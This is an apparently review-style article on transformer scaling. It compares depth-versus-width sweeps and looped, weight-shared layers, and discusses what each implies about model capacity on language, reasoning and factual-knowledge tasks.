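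Each attention layer uses the output of the layer before it three times, as query, key and value. After L layers the output can therefore combine (3^L − 1)/2 input vectors, which is 364 for six layers. While L is below log₃ W, where W is the width, the separation rank grows doubly exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. This threshold is about six layers for a width of 768. Beyond it, the vectors that pass between layers are too narrow to use the extra combinations, and the logarithm of the rank becomes roughly proportional to W × L, so depth loses its advantage over width.

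Levine and colleagues tested this on ordinary transformers with 6 to 48 layers and about 1 million to 600 million parameters. They compared networks of different depths at the same P. At small sizes the deeper network had no advantage and sometimes did worse, which the theory had not predicted. At larger sizes the deeper network had the lower loss. The width at which it pulled ahead closely followed

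ln W = 5.04 + 0.0555 L

By this formula, the useful depth increases by about 12 layers each time the width doubles, whereas the theoretical threshold rises by only 0.63 layers. The experiments therefore support a logarithmic relation between width and useful depth, but the useful depth grows about 20 times faster than in the simplified model.

A network can be too deep as well as too shallow, so Levine and colleagues read the fitted curve as the best depth for each network size. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the curve gives 42 layers, while the GPT-3 model of that size has 24. For the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, it gives 80 layers of width 13,500 instead of the actual 96 layers of width 12,288. That model is almost 300 times the size of the largest one they trained, so this projection is much less certain than the result for small models.

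Pretraining loss may also be a poor basis for choosing a model's shape. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) pretrained and fine-tuned more than 200 transformer configurations with 5 million to 30 billion parameters. They found that pretraining perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was often a misleading guide to performance on later tasks. Shape affected fine-tuned performance more than it affected perplexity, and they recommend a deep, narrow design called DeepNarrow. A sweep that reports only loss could therefore miss some of the benefit of depth. Tay and colleagues also warn that a design strategy found at small scale may not carry over to larger models.

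### Fixed-budget sweeps since 2025

In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) trained 22 models in five size groups, with about 50 million, 100 million, 500 million, 1 billion and 2 billion parameters. Widths ranged from 256 to 3,072 and depths from 3 to 80 layers. They trained each model on 350 billion tokens, far more than most earlier sweeps, so a shallow model could not perform best just because it learned faster at the start.

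Deeper models had consistently lower loss in the groups of 500 million parameters and above. This held on all four collections of web text that McLeish and colleagues tried, including three they had not used for training. Accuracy on eight standard benchmarks showed the same pattern. At 1 billion parameters, it rose with depth across models with 8 layers of width 2,560, 18 of width 1,792 and 36 of width 1,280. They also cite Google's Gemma 2 report, in which the deeper of two 9-billion-parameter models did slightly better across benchmarks, although the report gives few details of the comparison.

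The ranking changed when McLeish and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours instead of arithmetic operations, with wider models reaching a given loss sooner. This was largely because they trained with tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix across several processors. Wide matrices split efficiently, whereas the layers of a deep model still have to run one after another. They did not use pipeline parallelism, which assigns different layers to different processors and might favour other shapes. The GPU-hours result is useful for a team with a similar training setup, but it is not evidence about what the networks can learn.

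*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a 36-layer language model with a wider 9-layer one. Both had 1.01 billion parameters outside the vocabulary matrices and required the same amount of computation. The deeper model had the higher average benchmark score throughout training, and Bilibili, the Chinese video company that developed the models, chose 36 layers for its 1.9-billion-parameter model.

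This compares only one pair of models, and Li and colleagues did not find the depth at which the benefit stops. They also mention that depth increases memory use during training, because the stored signals between layers take up memory in proportion to L × W. The 36-layer model, at about half the width of the 9-layer one, therefore needs about twice as much memory for these signals.

These results show that 8 or 9 layers are too few for a billion parameters, but not whether 36 is close to the best depth or well below it.

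### Two laws for the growth of depth

*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* covers a finer grid at much smaller sizes. It has 152 shapes at 12 budgets from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. The depth with the lowest validation loss rose from 6 layers at the smallest budget to 20 at 10 million parameters and 40 at 50 million. A curve fitted to all the shapes gives

best depth ≈ 5.3 × (P / 1,000,000)^0.46

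The best width then grows as about P^0.27, where P is the parameter count, and depth should grow faster. A hundredfold increase in parameters means about 8.3 times as many layers and about 3.5 times the width.

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, reach the opposite conclusion from 30 models with 27 million to 7 billion parameters. They hold that the best depth grows as C^0.12 and the best width as C^0.34, where C is the compute used for training. To compare this with the other law, one has to express it in terms of P:

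P ∝ LW² ∝ C^(0.12 + 2 × 0.34) = C^0.80

L ∝ C^0.12 = P^(0.12/0.80) = P^0.15

When the parameter count grows 100-fold, the best depth only doubles, while the best width grows about sevenfold. Fahim and Karim conclude that many well-known models are several times too deep. By their formula, GPT-3 should have about 23 layers instead of 96.

The most useful part of their evidence is a pair of fixed-budget sweeps at about 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters:

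| Layers, 1.1 billion parameters | Loss | Layers, 3 billion parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.847 | 16 | 2.553 |
| 24 | 2.821 | 24 | 2.534 |
| 48 | 2.839 | 40 | 2.519 |
| 64 | 2.897 | 56 | 2.585 |
| 80 | 2.978 | 72 | 2.681 |

Only two models were trained at about 7 billion parameters. The 32-layer model had a loss of 2.298 and the 64-layer model had a loss of 2.417.

The experiments conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A smooth curve through the best 1.1-billion-parameter model and its two neighbours has its minimum at about 26 layers and puts 36 layers clearly ahead of 9, in agreement with Li and colleagues. McLeish and colleagues found 36 layers better than 18, whereas the same curve would put them about level. The papers disagree mainly about how quickly the best depth grows with parameter count.

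### Checking the exponents

The exponents 0.12 and 0.34 do not follow from the derivation Fahim and Karim give for them. They assume the network is below its critical depth, where their formula has no penalty for shape. The loss then depends on depth and width only through the product LW², so any split with the same product is equally good, and minimising the loss does not determine how to divide the budget. Inserting their numbers into the final formula gives about 0.28 for both exponents.

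Their measurements give a somewhat firmer basis. They find that the critical depth, beyond which adding layers at a fixed width raises the loss, grows as W^0.44. If designers always built networks at that depth, L would grow as P^0.18, so a hundredfold increase in parameters would multiply depth by 2.3. But the sweeps in the table do not clearly support this either. The best depth tested went from 24 to 40 as P grew 2.8-fold, which on its own would mean growth of about P^0.5. Fitting a curve through the best depth and its two neighbours in each sweep puts the minima at about 26 and 33 layers, which lowers the exponent to 0.24. The depths tested are too far apart to show whether the best depth grows slowly or quickly.

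Fahim and Karim also recommend a depth of at most about 2.5 times the natural logarithm of the width. But their own best model at 3 billion parameters has 40 layers of width 2,432, and the rule's maximum for that width is 19.

Several other weaknesses affect the paper to different degrees:

- **Seeds.** Every model used the same random seed. At width 512, the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. A difference of 0.03 that partly reverses with more layers could easily be noise. The penalties of 0.12 to 0.16 for the deepest models at 1 to 7 billion parameters are too large to dismiss this way.
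- **Parameter counts.** The paper lists the 64-layer model at 6.38 billion parameters in some places and 7.08 billion in others, with two different widths. The lower figure fits the stated formula at a width of 2,816. The model would then have 7% fewer parameters than its 32-layer rival, which under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues accounts for only about a tenth of the gap in loss.
- **The fit.** The exponent that describes how loss falls with parameter count is 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.65. The interval includes zero, so this fit cannot even establish that adding parameters lowers the loss. A formula that leaves so basic an effect undetermined is a poor basis for extrapolating to GPT-3.

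The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Fahim and Karim argue that gradients shrink as they travel back through the network, so the earliest layers of a deep model receive too weak a signal to learn. They measured this decay and found that its length scale grows with width W as about 2.06 × W^0.44 layers. At a width of 2,816 this comes to 68 layers, so the first layers of the 64-layer model should still receive a usable signal, and something else may have limited its performance.

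The law with the exponent of 0.46 was fitted to small models that read text byte by byte, with a vocabulary of 256 and a context of 256 bytes. Their attention heads have only four dimensions each, far fewer than in ordinary language models. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* makes no claim about large-scale training. The exponent also depends on the form of the fitted curve. A formula with separate terms for depth and width predicted the losses slightly less well than the one that gave 0.46, but it selected shapes closer to the best, with an average excess loss of 0.0016 compared with 0.0060.

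Extending the laws to a common set of sizes shows how far apart they are. The figures for Levine and colleagues come from their logarithmic formula:

| P | Levine and colleagues | P^0.46 law | Best depth tested by Fahim and Karim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 11 | 15 | no sweep |
| 50 million | 20 | 32 | no sweep |
| 1.1 billion | 41 | 132 | 24 |
| 3 billion | 48 | 209 | 40 |

At 1.1 billion parameters, the P^0.46 law predicts an optimal depth of 132 layers, but in the sweep by Fahim and Karim, loss was already rising between 24 and 48 layers and was much worse at 80. Unless their training recipe severely handicapped deep models, optimal depth must start growing more slowly than the law predicts somewhere above 50 million parameters.

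Under the logarithmic formula, the best depth grows more slowly as models get larger, from about P^0.46 near 10 million parameters to about P^0.15 by 4 billion. These exponents almost exactly match the two published ones. The match with 0.15 may be a coincidence, because Fahim and Karim's support for that number is weak. But a relation that slows with size fits the small sweep and the billion-parameter sweeps together better than any single power law does, and it also explains how experiments at different scales could produce such different rates.

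### Training recipes that account for depth

A comparison of shapes can also mislead if the training recipe suits one shape better. Fahim and Karim trained every model with a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and tested other rates only on a 16-layer model. Its loss rose from 3.05 to 3.11 at a rate of 0.0001 and to 3.15 at 0.0006. These increases were 0.06 and 0.10, while the losses of the two 7-billion-parameter models differed by 0.12. Li and colleagues found that raising the peak rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 0.0002 to 0.0005 gave a stable and significant advantage in benchmark scores.

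The single learning rate does not by itself explain why the deep models failed, because a rule that adjusts the rate for width and depth also gives nearly the same rate to every shape with the same parameter count. McLeish and colleagues divide a base rate by W√L, where W is width and L is depth. Since the parameter count P is about 12LW², W√L is about √(P/12), which depends only on P. For their three 1-billion-parameter models, the rule gives rates between 0.00065 and 0.00069.

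The rule matters when comparing models of different sizes. Between Fahim and Karim's smallest and largest models, W√L grows from about 362 to about 23,170, so the rule would cut the learning rate by a factor of 64, but they kept it constant. That rate may have suited some sizes better than others, which could distort any estimate of how the best depth grows with model size. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* also used one training recipe for all its shapes and did not tune it for depth.

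The studies also differ in their initial weights. McLeish and colleagues make the initial weights of the attention and feed-forward parts smaller in later layers, in proportion to 1/√(l + 1) for layer number l. Fahim and Karim report that they used no special methods for stabilising deep transformers, and acknowledge that such methods might raise the critical depth.

These adjustments are made because the blocks' contributions accumulate through the skip connections. At the start of training the blocks' outputs are random, so their variances add. If each block contributes a variance of 1, then 16 blocks contribute 16 and 64 blocks contribute 64, and the original signal gets lost in the noise. *Sliding Networks* (Zhou and Bordelon, 2026) measured GPT-2 at initialisation and found that the total squared contribution of the blocks was about 100 times the size of the input signal.

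Multiplying each block's output by 1/√L keeps the random total at 1 for any depth. But training changes all the blocks in related directions, so those changes add in proportion to L rather than √L. Under the 1/√L multiplier, training moves the output of a 64-block network eight times as far as that of a one-block network, so the learning rate has to be lower and each block learns less. Multiplying by 1/L instead keeps the combined change constant without lowering the learning rate, but the random part shrinks towards zero as the network gets deeper.

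Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argue for the 1/L version, called CompleteP. They show in theory that other rules can leave layers in a "lazy" state, in which each layer learns only features close to a linear approximation of itself, so extra layers and non-linearity bring little benefit. Under CompleteP, a learning rate tuned on a shallow model also works on a deeper one. They report that CompleteP trains models 12% to 34% more efficiently than the previous best method and keeps a wider range of width-to-depth ratios efficient.

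If the rules for setting initial weights and learning rates change which shapes are efficient, then the best depth found in any sweep depends partly on those rules. Better rules should shrink the penalty for choosing a deep shape, and might remove some of the difference between the two growth laws. Nobody has settled this by repeating Fahim and Karim's sweep with CompleteP, which would be the obvious experiment.

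Zhou and Bordelon's work suggests that the 1/L rule can be improved on. They look for rules that preserve both the learning in each layer and the random variation between layers. In small tests on image classifiers and a transformer trained on Shakespeare's text, such rules matched the 1/L rule's training loss with an estimated 20% to 40% fewer parameters.

Zhou and Bordelon also describe an unusually clean way to test depth. They take two consecutive layers, each of which reads the vector passed along the network and adds to it, and place them side by side as a single layer with twice as many hidden units. The parameter count and the width of the vector stay the same, and the only loss is that the second layer no longer receives what the first one added. When they regrouped the Shakespeare transformer this way, the version with a single wide block had the lowest training loss. These were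 tiny models trained for 5,000 steps, and the result concerns training loss only, so it does not tell us much about large language models. It does show that adding depth at a fixed parameter count does not always lower training loss.

### How the data could set the balance

Even if all the recipes were ideal, there might be no universal exponent, because the best shape could depend on the data. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses this dependence for a simplified transformer with linear attention. Each input is a list of example points that follow a linear rule, and the network has to infer the rule and apply it to a new point. Every list has a different rule, so the network cannot memorise the answer.

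A network of this kind can solve the task by gradient descent, with each layer performing one step. The number of steps it needs depends on how the inputs vary. If the inputs have the same statistical structure in every list, training can store a correction for that structure in the weights, and a single layer is enough when the lists are long. This solution is brittle, because the stored correction is wrong once the structure changes. If the structure differs randomly from list to list, training has no fixed correction to store, and extra layers help however long the lists are.

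In the second case, Bordelon and colleagues find that the loss has separate terms for training time, for the length of the lists, for width and for depth. The last two are

a / W^(νβ) + b / L^β

where β measures how easy the target is to learn and ν how quickly the variance of the inputs falls from one direction to the next. Widening the network alone leaves the depth term in place, and deepening it alone leaves the width term. Compute grows with LW², and the best use of it is to keep the two terms in proportion, which means L ∝ W^ν. In terms of parameters, depth should then grow as

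L ∝ P^(ν / (ν + 2))

When ν = 1, the exponent is one third, and depth and width grow at the same rate. An exponent of 0.46 corresponds to a ν of about 1.7, and an exponent of 0.15 to a ν of about 0.35, which means the variance falls very slowly. The theory is therefore consistent with either growth law, and testing it would require measuring ν for real text independently of the sweeps. The model also solves only linear regression, with a simplified form of attention, though Bordelon and colleagues found that depth still helped with ordinary softmax attention.

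The theory, unlike the sweeps, suggests that depth is useful to the extent that the network has to carry out a procedure on material it has not seen before, while width helps it represent more features of the input. If so, a language model trained mostly on mathematics should need a different split between depth and width from one trained on simple stories, even with the same P.

### Do the later layers contribute?

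A different objection comes from studies of trained models. According to McLeish and colleagues, work such as *The unreasonable ineffectiveness of the deeper layers* (Gromov and others, 2024) suggests that a network's later layers do less than its earlier ones and can be pruned. If so, the parameters in those layers are largely wasted, and a wide, shallow model could use them better.

McLeish and colleagues reply with their own benchmarks, in which accuracy rose with depth at equal compute. This is compatible with the pruning result. Pruning tests how much a trained network depends on its existing layers, while comparing depths at a fixed budget tests whether a network does better when more of its parameters go into layers from the start. A trained network may spread its work over all its layers, so that losing a few does little damage, and still have learned more than a shallower network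 could.

Diminishing returns would also produce both results. If part of the loss falls in proportion to 1/L, as in the fit in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, then going from 9 to 18 layers at constant width lowers the loss by 0.056 times that term's coefficient. Going from 36 to 72 lowers it by 0.014 times the coefficient, with four times as many new layers. The late layers still reduce the loss, but each contributes little. Whether they are worth adding depends on how much the same parameters would reduce the loss as extra width.

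The benchmark reply is limited because the 1-billion-parameter comparison stops at 36 layers, and few people dispute that 36 layers beat 8. The objection is more serious for models with 80 or 100 layers, for which there is no comparable evidence with a fixed number of parameters. The deepest model in Fahim and Karim's 7-billion-parameter comparison has only 64 layers.

Studies disagree about which layers are underused. Fahim and Karim argue that the earliest layers learn too little because the gradient is weak by the time it reaches them, while the pruning work points to the layers near the output. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) suggests that the middle layers need less width. It compares 500-million-parameter transformers whose width changes from layer to layer, and the best were wide at both ends and narrowest in the middle. The experimenters had expected the opposite, because researchers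 often associate the middle layers with processing meaning. The sweeps of depth against width described above all gave every layer of a model the same width, so they may have compared only shapes that put some of their parameters in the wrong layers.

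## What happens when layers are reused?

Running the same block of layers more times increases a network's depth without changing its width or parameter count. For example, a network that runs one block of four layers six times executes 24 layers but stores the parameters of only four. Sweeps with a fixed parameter budget can't vary depth alone, because they have to narrow a network to deepen it.

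How good a looped network looks depends on which ordinary network it is up against:

- An ordinary 4-layer network has the same number of parameters. If the looped network does better, the extra executed layers are the reason.
- An ordinary 24-layer network executes the same number of layers, at about the same compute per token, but has six times the parameters. If it does better, the reason is that its layers can differ from one another.

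The looped network would perform like the 4-layer network if parameter count alone set capacity, and like the 24-layer network if executed depth alone did. In their survey *Looped Transformers*, Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) warn that a benefit over a network with the same number of parameters may not hold against one with the same executed depth. Much of the disagreement about looping comes from confusing these two comparisons.

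### Image networks with shared weights

Eigen and colleagues made such comparisons in 2013 on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. Their networks had up to 16 layers after the first, with either shared or separate weights. With 108 feature maps and three later layers, using separate weights instead of shared ones raises P from 195,058 to 405,226. The researchers initialised each later layer to copy its input, because some of the deepest networks had trouble learning from ordinary random weights.

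| What changed | What stayed constant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of later layers | P and feature maps | More layers gave lower error, except for CIFAR-10 test error at 8 layers |
| P | Layers and feature maps | Separate weights gave lower error, but the gap closed among the best networks |
| Feature maps | Layers and P | Almost no difference |

At 8 layers, the training error on CIFAR-10 was still falling while the test error rose, which Eigen and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Extra passes through the same weights had let the network fit the training images more closely without adding parameters, so parameter count alone cannot explain the closer fit. But giving each layer separate weights also helped at the same depth, so the experiment as a whole favours using both depth and parameter count to measure capacity. Width affected the results only through the parameters it added.

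The networks were small and had only one pooling layer, and few had more than 8 later layers. As with ordinary convolutional layers, some of the gain from extra passes may have come from each unit taking input from more of the image. More recently, *Loo-P beyond Language* (2026) finds that looped transformers do well on vision tasks, as measured by training loss, compared with ordinary transformers that use the same compute.

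### Storing facts and combining them

In language models, the benefit of extra passes depends strongly on the task. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's test with invented biographies. They trained models of 1 million to 40 million parameters on facts about 20,000 to 500,000 people, with each biography appearing 1,000 times. Some models ran their layers once and others four times. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter, so quadrupling the executed depth did not let a model store more facts. The storage argument for counting parameters predicts this result.

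Zhu and colleagues then tested tasks that need few facts but many steps. In one of them, called Mano, the model reads a nested arithmetic expression and has to give the answer modulo 23 at once, without writing out any working. For example, + × 5 7 4 stands for 5 × 7 + 4, which is 39, or 16 modulo 23. The arithmetic tables are small, but the model has to work out the structure of the expression and carry out the operations in the right order. These are the percentages of correct answers on the longest expressions in each of three versions of the task:

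| Stored layers | Passes | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 | 1 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 12 | 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

At equal parameters, looping helped in all nine comparisons, often by a large margin, which supports the depth view. More surprisingly, the 3-layer network run four times also beat the 12-layer network, which has the same executed depth, at every length. On the longest expressions it scored 92.2% against 34.8%, while storing a quarter as many layers. The 12-layer network could have represented the same solution by giving its four groups of three layers identical weights, so training must have failed to find it within the training budget. He and colleagues found a similar failure in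 plain 56-layer image networks. Sharing weights seems to help here because the task repeats one operation many times.

The same group also trained networks to answer questions that chain three facts, such as who taught the instructor of a given person's colleague. They compared a 6-layer network that ran once with 6-layer networks that ran two or four times, and varied the number of different questions in the training set. Networks that ran more times needed fewer training questions to generalise to the rest. When trained on 120,000 questions, or 15% of all possible ones, they also learned faster.

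Zhu and colleagues conjecture that sharing weights greatly reduces the set of functions that training has to search. They also prove that a looped transformer can follow links in a graph using a number of passes that grows only with the logarithm of the longest path. Each pass joins known paths end to end, so paths of one link become paths of two, then four, then eight. Composing the tent function with itself doubles its number of pieces in the same way. The construction needs a width of twice the number of points in the graph and uses a simplified form of attention, so it shows what looping can do in principle but does not explain the measured gains.

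Their full-size models, called Ouro, show a similar split between knowledge and reasoning. Ouro 1.4B stores 24 layers and runs them four times. It scored 82.4% on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, where Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with almost three times the parameters, scored 59.6%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Ouro scored 67.4% and Qwen3-4B 73.2%. The models were trained on different data, so looping may not have caused either gap. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) also objects to comparing models by parameter count alone. It argues that the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters, because training with four passes takes about four times as much computation.

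Extra passes through the reused layers help only within the range that training covered. Ouro 1.4B scored 41.2% on MMLU after one pass, 60.4% after two, 66.7% after three and 67.5% after four, the number it was trained with. After eight passes, its score fell to 64.5%.

### How much one more pass is worth

A pass through shared layers evidently adds something, but less than new layers would. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* measures the difference using 116 training runs of models that all execute 20 layers. An ordinary model stores all 20. A looped model runs its first two and last two layers once, and between them a shared block of 8, 4 or 2 layers runs two, four or eight times, respectively. Models of the same width therefore need nearly the same compute per token and differ mainly in how many parameters they store.

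The experimenters fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which looped parameters count more than once:

loss = E + A/(P₁ + r^φ × P₂)^a + B/n^b

P₁ is the number of parameters that run once, P₂ the number in the shared block, and r the number of passes through that block. If φ were 0, repeating the block would add nothing and only stored parameters would matter. If φ were 1, each pass would be as good as a new set of layers. The fit gave φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

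A block that runs four times therefore counts as 4^0.46, or about 1.89 times its size. The four-pass model has 4 layers that run once and 4 looped layers worth 1.89 each, which makes 4 + 7.6 = 11.6 layers out of the ordinary model's 20. If the ordinary model has 1 billion parameters, the looped one stores about 410 million, including a small extra matrix that feeds the original input back in at every pass. It reaches the loss of an ordinary model with about 580 million parameters trained on the same number of tokens, but costs as much to train as the model with 1 billion. The same sum for other numbers of passes gives:

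| Passes | Layers stored | Layers executed | Equivalent ordinary layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 20 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 6 | 20 | 9.2 |

In every row for a looped model, the equivalent number falls between the number of layers stored and the number executed, so neither measure is enough on its own. Stored parameters come closer, since the formula fits the runs better with φ fixed at 0 than at 1. At equal training compute, the best looped models with two passes had a loss 0.03 to 0.06 higher than the best ordinary models, and those with eight passes had a loss 0.09 to 0.12 higher. A pair of runs with about 20 times the largest budget in the main experiment had a gap of 0.061 with four passes, in line with the smaller runs. Repeating the experiment at 18 and 24 executed layers left φ almost unchanged, at 0.47.

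This exponent agrees with the 0.46 in the law for the best depth of small byte-level models only by coincidence.

Nor is φ a fixed property of looping. The experimenters changed two things and fitted it again, this time on the four smaller budgets, where the original design gives 0.45:

- **Truncated training** sends the learning signal back through only the last half of the passes. This cut φ to 0.38. The loss still fell at a given compute budget, because the method saves about 30% of the training compute per token and the models could train on more text.
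- **Hyper-connections** carry two parallel versions of the vector from pass to pass and mix them with learned weights. This raised φ to 0.65, and models with two passes sometimes matched or beat the ordinary ones.

With four passes, a looped layer is worth about 1.7 ordinary layers under truncated training and about 2.5 with hyper-connections. The stored parameters and executed depth are the same in both cases, which supports critics who say size alone cannot measure what a network can do. The 2.5 figure may slightly overstate the benefit of looping, because the experimenters did not add hyper-connections to the ordinary models.

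Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Truncate or Not?* with nearly 600 training runs. They kept each model's stored parameters fixed and increased the executed depth, up to 16 passes. Under their formula, a looped block counts as at most about 3.0 times its size. Two fully trained passes count as 1.91 times the block's size, four as 2.50 and eight as 2.80. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* gives 1.38, 1.89 and 2.60. The values in *Truncate or Not?* may be higher because its models store only 8 to 16 layers, and a shallow network benefits more from extra depth.

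Xiong and colleagues find that models without looping make the best use of training compute when the number of parameters is free to vary, but looping twice is only slightly less efficient. A looped model with 344 million parameters reached a loss of 2.36, while the best ordinary model trained with similar compute, which had 471 million parameters, reached 2.37. The looped model had 27% fewer parameters and used 8% more compute.

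Looping can beat ordinary layers at equal compute in a different kind of language model. A masked diffusion model starts from text with hidden words and fills them in over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Diffusion Language Models*, trained such models with 12 layers and 170 million parameters, and looped only some of the layers. At each training step they drew the number of passes at random, usually from 1 to 12. They gave every model the same total training compute, so models with more looping saw less text. In a short test, the ordinary model had a loss of 3.798:

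| Layers looped | Average layers executed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 3.743 |
| 2 | 23 | 3.729 |
| 4 | 34 | 3.793 |
| 7 | 50.5 | 3.857 |
| 12 | 78 | 3.933 |

The position of the looped layers also mattered. Looping two layers near the start gave 3.729, and looping the last two gave 3.777. All these models have the same P, so parameter count does not predict the differences. More executed depth helped only up to a point. In longer runs, the model that looped two layers beat its unlooped counterpart by 8.5 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. It also beat deeper unlooped models that used similar compute per step. Autoregressive models, which generate text from left to right, may also gain from looping early layers. Le and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeating an early block lowered the loss at equal compute once the compute budget was large enough.

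### Reasoning gains and knowledge losses

*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary and looped language models both at equal parameters and at equal executed depth. The researchers trained ordinary and looped versions of two models and tested them on 22 benchmarks. The table shows the larger design, which has 24 layers and 1.7 billion parameters in its ordinary form. All its versions were trained on about 400 billion tokens.

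| Model | Stored layers | Executed layers | Loss on new text | Closed-book questions | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 4 | 2.29 | 10.4 | 2.2 | 16.6 |
| Looped | 4 | 24 | 2.12 | 15.1 | 3.4 | 33.8 |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 2.01 | 17.3 | 5.4 | 35.4 |
| Looped | 12 | 24 | 2.07 | 15.3 | 3.3 | 41.2 |
| Looped, middle layers only | 12 | 24 | 2.05 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 39.9 |
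| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 18.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |

Closed-book questions are factual questions to be answered without a text to consult. Reasoning primitives are small exercises such as copying words or following a chain of variable assignments to find a final value.

At equal parameters, the effect of looping depends on how many layers the network stores. With four stored layers, looping improved every score and doubled the one for reasoning primitives, so a very shallow network gains a great deal from extra depth. It also answered more factual questions correctly. Looping cannot have enlarged its store of facts if the biography experiments are right, but it may have made the stored facts easier to retrieve. With 12 stored layers, looping the whole stack still raised the reasoning-primitives score by almost 6 points, but it worsened the loss on new text and the scores for facts and maths.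 Looping only the middle layers avoided most of this damage.

At equal executed depth, the looped models with 12 stored layers did better than the ordinary 24-layer model on reasoning primitives and worse on everything else in the table. The worse results on text prediction and factual knowledge fit the view that capacity depends on parameter count. The looped models have fewer parameters and the same executed depth, so neither measure explains their gain on reasoning primitives, which must come from the sharing itself. In the smaller design, which has 32 layers, the gain appeared only when the looped model stored at least 16 layers, and it was small, about one point.

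"Reasoning" is also too broad a word for these gains, because the looped models solved at most half as many maths word problems as the ordinary 24-layer model. Le and colleagues report the opposite result from an earlier experiment by Saunshi and others, which also compared a 12-layer block run twice with an ordinary 24-layer model. In that experiment, the looped model scored 34.3 on maths word problems against 29.3 for the ordinary model, but was worse at predicting text (a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40). *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* reports no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on maths problems or reasoning primitives, and three repeated runs at its largest budget gave gaps no bigger than the random variation. The evidence that looping improves reasoning at equal executed depth is therefore strong for artificial tasks such as Mano, but mixed for tasks closer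 to ordinary language.

In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, the ordinary models did best on factual knowledge at every compute budget. But fitting φ to the loss on factual questions alone gave 0.58, higher than for text in general, and fitting it to questions about a given passage gave 0.71. If only stored facts mattered, φ for factual questions should be close to 0. These models had probably not reached their storage limit. In the biography tests, each fact appears 1,000 times and storage is the limit, whereas a model that reads web text once may be held back more by how well it learns and retrieves what it has seen.

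When models are matched only on parameter count, looping looks better across the board, as one would expect when the looped model also uses more compute. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) compares a 12-layer model of about 200 million parameters, in which each layer can repeat up to three times, with an ordinary model of equal size. The looped model needed 22% fewer bits to encode maths text and 5% fewer for commonsense questions. The gain was again larger for maths, but this comparison doesn't show whether the extra compute was well spent.

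Kapl and colleagues also trained ordinary models by starting with a shallow network and deepening it during training. They did this by copying layers in the middle, which then developed separately. The finished model has the same depth, width and parameter count as the standard 24-layer model. The better of two versions scored 48.0 on reasoning primitives and 18.2 on maths word problems, compared with 34.6 and 13.6 for the standard model. It matched the standard model's loss on new text and used about 80% of the training compute. This is better evidence for the critics of size measures than any of the looped results, because the two models are the same size by every measure and differ only in how they were trained.

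Having few layers may hurt most on tasks that require keeping track of several things at once. In *Looped GPT-BERT*, Fan, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 7.48 million words of English. The ordinary model had 12 layers and 29.9 million parameters, and the looped ones had 4 layers and 12.18 million. The tests included BLiMP, in which the model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, and entity tracking, in which it has to work out the state of various objects after a series of changes. Two training mixtures differed in how often the models practised filling in hidden words and how often they practised predicting the next one.

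| Model | BLiMP, 1:3 mixture | Entity tracking, 1:3 mixture | Entity tracking, 1:1 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 12 layers | 70.5 | 22.9 | 38.7 |
| 4 layers, 1 pass | 65.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 |
| 4 layers, 3 passes | 71.2 | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| 4 layers, 6 passes | 70.5 | 28.7 | 13.1 |
| 4 layers, 12 passes | 71.2 | 15.8 | 17.2 |

On grammar, three passes were enough to make up for the eight missing layers, which favours executed depth as the measure of capacity. On entity tracking, seven of the eight looped results were still below the ordinary model's. Fan and colleagues suggest that four sets of weights are too few for the different transformations that tracking several objects requires. That favours parameter count, or at least the number of distinct layers.

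The exception is the model with six passes under the 1:3 mixture, which scored 28.7, almost 6 points more than the ordinary model. But models with three and twelve passes scored only 16.5 and 15.8, and Fan and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed, so the 28.7 could easily be a fluke. Changing the mixture of objectives alone moved the ordinary model's score by 16 points, more than any change in the number of passes did.

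## Does depth help with new combinations and longer problems?

Most experiments on depth and width test a network on the same kind of data it trained on. Such tests can hide a benefit of depth, because two different rules may fit the training data equally well and agree on every test example from the same source.

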